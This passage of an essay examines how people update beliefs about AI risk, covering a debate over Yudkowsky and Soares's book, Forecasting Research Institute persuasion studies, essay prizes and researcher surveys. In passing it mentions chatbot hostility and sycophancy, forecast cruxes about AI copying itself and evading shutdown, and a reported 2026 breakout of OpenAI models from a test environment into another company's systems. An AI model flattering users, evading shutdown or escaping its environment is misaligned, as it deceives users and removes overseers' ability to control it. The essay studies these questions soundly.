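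This objection is stronger because it describes the inconsistency that the last column of the forecasters' table can reveal. Suppose an episode like Sydney is 90% likely if alignment is very hard and 60% likely if it is manageable, while a quick and lasting fix is 70% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second. Someone who starts at 50% and counts only the episode will end at 60%, but counting the fix as well would bring them to 54%. Each omission has a small effect, but an author who always leaves out what happened after the episode will become far too confident.

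Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a fix for a weak system is little evidence about a strong one, and Collier herself doubts that current techniques would work on much more capable systems. But then Sydney's behavior is also little evidence about a strong system.

### The reply and the concession

A researcher at MIRI published a long reply that tried to answer most of the review's points. The review had claimed that the book's authors learned nothing from current AI. The researcher noted that the book is full of examples from current systems and describes the people who study their inner workings as heroes. On Sydney, the researcher denied that anyone had solved alignment even for existing models and offered to bet on what a survey of alignment researchers would show. Another reader pointed out that Collier had claimed only that open hostility had become rare.

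The researcher also disputed Collier's account of the original argument. As he remembered it, the main worry was that nobody knew how to encode the right values by hand, or how to encode a process that would arrive at them. The possibility that values would change during self-improvement had never been the main concern. This is one person's memory, and "encode" may include making the AI care about those values, but his account sounds more like Barnett's version of MIRI's old view than Yudkowsky's.

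A second MIRI employee questioned Collier's claim that the motives behind bad behaviour in current AI are easy to understand. Collier had attributed sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter their users, to companies' desire to keep people engaged. Many researchers suspect instead that it comes from training on human ratings, since people like flattery. But when one research team tested this, training harder for human approval increased only some kinds of sycophancy, and the model was already sycophantic before that training began. If nobody knows why current models misbehave, their misbehaviour is weak evidence about future AI for either side.

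The main dispute was about takeoff. Collier had written that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion of the kind Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson. The researcher answered that the authors had deliberately written their fictional scenario without one. In it, the AI can't improve itself much until after it has taken control. He also compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, even if they already know a great deal about spacecraft.

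Collier responded in the comments that she had tried several drafts with finer distinctions between kinds of takeoff before choosing "the most extreme formulation", which she now agreed was "not accurate". She still held that the book's argument needs a radical break between the first AI able to take over the world and everything before it. Without such a break, people could learn from weaker systems, and the authors could not claim that every attempt at alignment was bound to fail.

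The researcher also conceded that the book does not show that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He hoped the book would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, but he would be surprised if reading it made anyone as confident as Yudkowsky.

The critic and the defender therefore both changed a stated position within one discussion, and no new AI model was involved. Someone at MIRI, though not either author, accepted criticism. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky had told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

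Collier's accusation that the authors never update is also too broad. By her own account, Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong to doubt neural networks. He changed his mind about which technology would lead to advanced AI, but not about the outcome he expects from it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much his prediction of the outcome relied on the technology, and Collier is right that the book gives readers too little help in judging this.

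### What would count against the view

An observer can ask people who have not changed their position what would change it. In 2023, for example, Barnett invited Soares to name a kind of moral reasoning that people can do but that AI models still could not do by, say, 2028.

Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, or on text with the AI safety community's ideas removed, and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect upcoming models to propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's early proposal for what an AI should aim at. If one did, he would count this as "at least some evidence" that it could think deeply about the subject. But he said the test was only tangentially related to the ability that mattered, and that even a model that passed might not be safe to rely on.

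Bensinger thought GPT-4 would be a reason for much more optimism if somebody could show a specific way to use it to solve part of the alignment problem. This condition is more practical and a better test for an outsider, because people are already trying to meet it, though they may disagree about which part of the problem a given result has solved.

Neither test directly addresses whether an AI cares about people. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares still rest much of their case on the difference between prediction and what they call steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* argues that excellent predictors will make similar predictions, while minds that are excellent at getting what they want may want entirely different things. Another page, *If AIs are trained on human data*, allows that human concepts might become tangled up in an AI's drives,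 but argues that caring about people in exactly the right way is still a narrow target.

On this view, almost any good behaviour from a weaker system is compatible with disaster later. That may be true, and if it is, the authors are right not to be reassured by well-behaved chatbots. But when rival views predict the same behaviour, observing it doesn't favour one view over another. Yudkowsky's having kept his conclusion through every model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is therefore no reason to believe it. An outsider has to judge it by the arguments, or by another kind of evidence, such as research on the internal processes that produce these systems' behaviour.

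## How far do arguments move people when someone measures it?

Every case so far starts from a position that changed, or didn't, and works backwards to a cause. Researchers can also work forwards by recording what people believe, having them argue with opponents for weeks or months, and then asking them again. If little else happens in between, the difference shows roughly how much the arguments changed their beliefs.

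### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or threats to humanity in general. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, so its release can't have influenced the forecasts.

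*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Later they saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

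AI experts and superforecasters hardly moved each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An argument with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would have been enough to move one median to the other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. One would also expect this pattern if the danger really is distant. They also observe that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is harder to explain that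 way, and it suggests that these people had not argued with many typical opponents before.

Participants gave more mundane explanations. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one said that he had changed his mind in many good conversations but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament may therefore have exposed participants to rather little argument, spread over 59 questions.

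### Eight weeks on AI alone

FRI ran a more intensive test in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

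The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky. Both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

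The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Raised their forecast | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |

(One more sceptic corrected a typing error.) The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the worried median was still 208 times the sceptical one at the end, down from 333 times at the start.

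Misunderstanding does not explain this well, since the two groups' lists largely matched when FRI asked them for the best arguments on each side. Still, 15 of the 22 people revised their forecasts for some reason other than a typing error. Experience in other fields is similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated.

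### Why the 22 people moved

Rosenberg and colleagues published each person's first and last forecast, along with any reason they gave. The forecasts of the six worried people who changed theirs fell by a total of 55 percentage points. Three of the six, who account for 38 of those points, cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown much stronger since the release of GPT-4 in March. Events therefore seem to have moved this group more than arguments did, even in a study of argument, but that result depends heavily on one person, who went from 60% to 30% and described the public response as only part of the reason. Without that person, the others who cited the response account for 8 of the remaining 25 points.

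Discussion did cause some of the other changes. The most worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI might take control without killing everyone. A sceptic raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they accepted that an AI might have no connection with people at all.

Comparing only a person's first and last forecasts can hide the effect of an argument. Another sceptic started at 3% and raised their estimate after a conversation about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off. They later lowered it because they expected regulation to hold the technology back, and finished at 2%.

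One sceptic raised their forecast tenfold without any new evidence. When asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, they said about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised this meant their current forecast was too low. They were right to raise it, because someone who expects future evidence to increase a probability on average should increase it now.

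The same rule limits how likely a low forecast is to rise by much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%. So even a sceptic who responds perfectly to good arguments will barely move in most studies.

### What they said would change their minds

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's view. For the most promising, each person estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and what they would think of the main question if it happened. These are some of the group medians:

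| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptical: chance of event | Sceptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills people in two incidents, the second larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| At least two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
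| Most people who study it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

Theoretical reasoning did little to persuade the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations. Proof that an AI could evade shutdown would multiply their median forecast by ten. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment. An accepted solution would nearly end their fears but would not affect the median sceptic.

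Each group would also learn a lot if people on its own side changed their minds. The five researchers in the table include Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Richard Ngo, and if three of the five halved their estimates, the worried group's median would fall to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly not conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. Karnofsky changed his mind in much the same way. He credited the change mainly to learning what experts thought.

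To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how much each person should expect to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives some event a 35% chance, and would go to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. The value of the question to her is

0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%)

where D measures the distance from an old probability p to a new one q:

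D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For Alice, this comes to about 2% of what she would learn from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the worried group had a question worth 5% or more to them on this measure, and for the sceptics the figure was nearly 10%. But a question can be informative to both sides without bringing their views closer together. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement is about evaluators and shutdown, and its answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

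These conditional forecasts are fragile. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that escalating deadly incidents would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. Two worried participants would have lowered their forecasts if evaluators found that AI could evade shutdown. One of them would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that only a well-aligned system would willingly show its abilities to its testers. The worried group also predicted that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but soon afterwards three members lowered theirs because of the political response to AI.

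The groups were closer on other questions. Both expected AI to outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, at 88% and 90%. The worried group gave a 40% chance to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or widespread misery, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when such outcomes might happen. A sceptic who came to expect disaster in 2150 instead of 2450 would have changed their mind a great deal without changing their answer to the main question. In the discussion of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a shorter summary of the study, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

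### Paying for criticism

A funder can also offer money to anyone who changes its mind. Two prizes did this, and both were larger than the AI 2027 team's bounty, which paid people for finding mistakes.

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced the first in September 2022. It published its own probabilities and said how far an essay would have to move them to win. For example, it gave a 15% chance that people would lose control of AGI, with disastrous results, if somebody developed it by 2070. An essay that moved that estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and larger moves would win more. These thresholds correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.3 downwards and 3 upwards. That is a lot for a single essay to achieve, but a good one could do it. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund had awarded the prizes, so nobody learned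 whether any entry would have met the thresholds.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043, or on the chance of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, started with estimates ranging from about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and a third for clarifying the concepts, so an essay could earn marks for being useful without changing any judge's probabilities.

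Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries, six of which shared $225,000. The winners listed in Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* included an argument that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default. Some readers took the list to mean that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried. An organiser replied that sceptical winners were no surprise, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own views. He added that he would not interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton".

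Readers also asked which entries had changed a judge's mind, and by how much. The announcement of the winners didn't give this information, so the contest revealed less about how entries influenced judges than readers could expect from its rules. Open Philanthropy did give FRI a separate $75,000 for the tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Those results included arguments, but they also recorded what several dozen good forecasters believed.

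### Three reasons for small movement

Judges whose views barely change may be unreceptive to criticism, or they may have read weak essays or essays whose arguments they had already taken into account. In the last case, their views should not change at all. A judge who adjusted for an argument in 2021 would count it twice by adjusting again in 2023.

Each explanation implies something different. If the arguments are weak, well-informed outsiders with no stake should also be unpersuaded. If the judges had already considered the arguments, they should be able to state them before reading them, and people new to the subject should change their minds even though the judges do not. If the judges do not listen to opposing arguments, they will probably accept equally weak ones for their own side.

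Before the contest, the philosopher David Thorstad had asked Open Philanthropy to add outside judges, which would have been a partial check. He thought that a group with strong and unusual views would mostly reward essays that confirmed those views. Schukraft answered that the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which outsiders could not represent, but he admitted that its staff might fail to recognise an excellent point from people who argue in a different style. A second panel of outsiders, without a vote, would have met both concerns. Staff would still have judged whether an essay changed their minds, and the outsiders could have shown whether the change was justified, which staff could not show themselves.

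In the two FRI studies, the worried participants were more likely than the sceptics to have already considered the opposing arguments. Many of the worried worked on AI safety and must have heard the argument that killing everyone is difficult. Some of the superforecasters had apparently thought little about AI risk before 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander therefore suspected that the tournament had been too short for them, but the sceptics in the follow-up spent far longer on the subject and still changed their views very little.

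That leaves two possible explanations for the sceptics, that the arguments were weak or that they were unwilling to listen. The second is somewhat less likely because they distrusted long chains of reasoning about new technology in general and named demonstrations that would change their minds. A person can hold that standard in good faith, but argument alone will rarely persuade them. This is a serious limitation when a danger may not become visible until it is too late to prevent.

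### What moved after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It ran one survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and another in the autumn of 2023:

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome |
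|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The date moved by one year in six years, and then by thirteen years in little more than a year. Nothing in the FRI studies comes close to that. It is natural to conclude that a chatbot moved forecasts much further than months of argument could.

The last column is a problem for that conclusion. The FRI studies measured changes in how dangerous people thought AI was, and the median researcher's estimate of the danger did not change either. It stayed at 5%, though this may hide small changes because people tend to give round numbers. ChatGPT seems to have changed what researchers thought about timing, much as language models did for Scott Aaronson and Geoffrey Hinton. The thirteen-year shift in dates and the shift of two hundredths of a percentage point in extinction risk are answers to different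 questions, so they are not directly comparable.

The surveys also did not follow the same people. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so part of the shift could come from a change in who was surveyed. In both years, only about one in six of the invited researchers took part. The answers also depended on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116, which is 69 years later for what sounds like nearly the same event. The forecast for occupations was also 48 years earlier than it had been in 2022. The direction of the change is therefore much more reliable than its size.

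The timing of the shift fits ChatGPT and GPT-4 well, but GPT-3 came out during the six years when survey answers barely changed. Either the later models were much stronger evidence, or most researchers didn't grasp what GPT-3 meant until millions of people were using its successor. If the second explanation is right, something besides the technology changed between the surveys, and the surge of discussion in early 2023 is an obvious candidate.

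### When forecasts miss

Forecasting panels offer a different test, because their members state in advance what they expect. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in FRI's tournament had answers. Overall, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models in fact reached:

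| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more about the speed of AI. Each of the three results favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 3.5. Multiplying them gives a factor of about 17, but that is too high because all three reflect the same surprise about language models. The results don't show who is right about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two groups often agreed about short-term progress while disagreeing about where it would lead.

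In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter predicted how that year would go. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
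| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI exceeded the forecasts in hacking and revenue and fell slightly short in software. Epoch's author did not think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of the software result. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later, so neither side had much reason from that year's results to move towards the other. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still give a late date for AGI because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

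Comparing forecasts with results shows who should have changed their views. Finding out who did requires asking the same people again. The *AI 2027* team in effect did this by logging its own forecasts, which moved later when progress disappointed in 2025 and earlier when it sped up in 2026. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, does this on a larger scale. It surveys the same few hundred experts every month and asks for their reasons. The group's makeup can change only if members drop out. The surveys are also much closer together than the AI Impacts surveys, which were a year or more apart.

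### What the comparison supports

The FRI studies are good evidence only that a few months of organised argument did not bring people with opposed, settled views on AI catastrophe much closer together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast debates about AI, draws on the same experience and suggests that observers may get more from a map of such a dispute than participants get from trying to settle it.

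This evidence doesn't show that arguments rarely move people. FRI chose the 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and only four started above 1% but below 10%, where an undecided person would probably be. One of the readers whom Christiano's essay moved towards gradual takeoff had no firm view beforehand. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that Karnofsky took. The follow-up didn't control for outside events, since it began within three weeks of GPT-4's release and had no comparison group of people who made forecasts over the same weeks without debating.

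Events rarely come without arguments. The participant who went from 60% to 30% mentioned a public statement about AI risk signed by many of the field's leading figures. That statement was both an event and expert testimony, and it was part of a public debate that GPT-4 had helped to start. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in late 2023 had lived through months of the same debate, so their thirteen-year shift reflects the combined effect of the models and the arguments.

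### Better records

Some improvements would cost little. Tournament participants asked for live calls and for teams of three to five people, and FRI has suggested longer projects with in-person meetings. A study could also randomly assign people to debate now or six months later. Both groups would see the same news, so the difference between their views during those six months would be due to the debate.

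Prize judges could record their probabilities before and after reading each essay and note whether they already knew its main argument. That would separate the essays that failed to persuade from those that came too late to have any effect.

Recorded cruxes are useful only if somebody returns to them. FRI's 22 participants said in 2023 how they would respond to an AI that evaded shutdown, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. FRI's question requires a formal conclusion by evaluators, so the breakout does not settle it, but it is close enough to make a second round of forecasts worthwhile. If the sceptics who said they would change their forecasts have not done so, they should be able to explain what the breakout lacked.

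Conditional forecasts make that kind of check possible in numbers, and a changelog with one reason per line keeps the causes apart. Lifland's log has a single two-year revision with two reasons, which nobody can now divide between them. Alice, from FRI's example, could keep hers like this:

| Date | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 20% → 26% | The event happened. She had said she would go to 28%, but the system involved was weaker than she had imagined |
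| 9 March | 26% → 22% | A critic showed that the test was easier than it looked, which she had not considered |
| 2 June | 22% → 22% | She read a second critic, whose argument she had already allowed for in January |

People usually leave out the last line. Without it, a reader would see no change in June and could not tell whether Alice had weighed the criticism or never opened it. Her reasons could still be mistaken, as the psychologists' experiments suggest, but she would have written them down before she knew the outcome, and a reader could compare her forecast of 28% with what she did.
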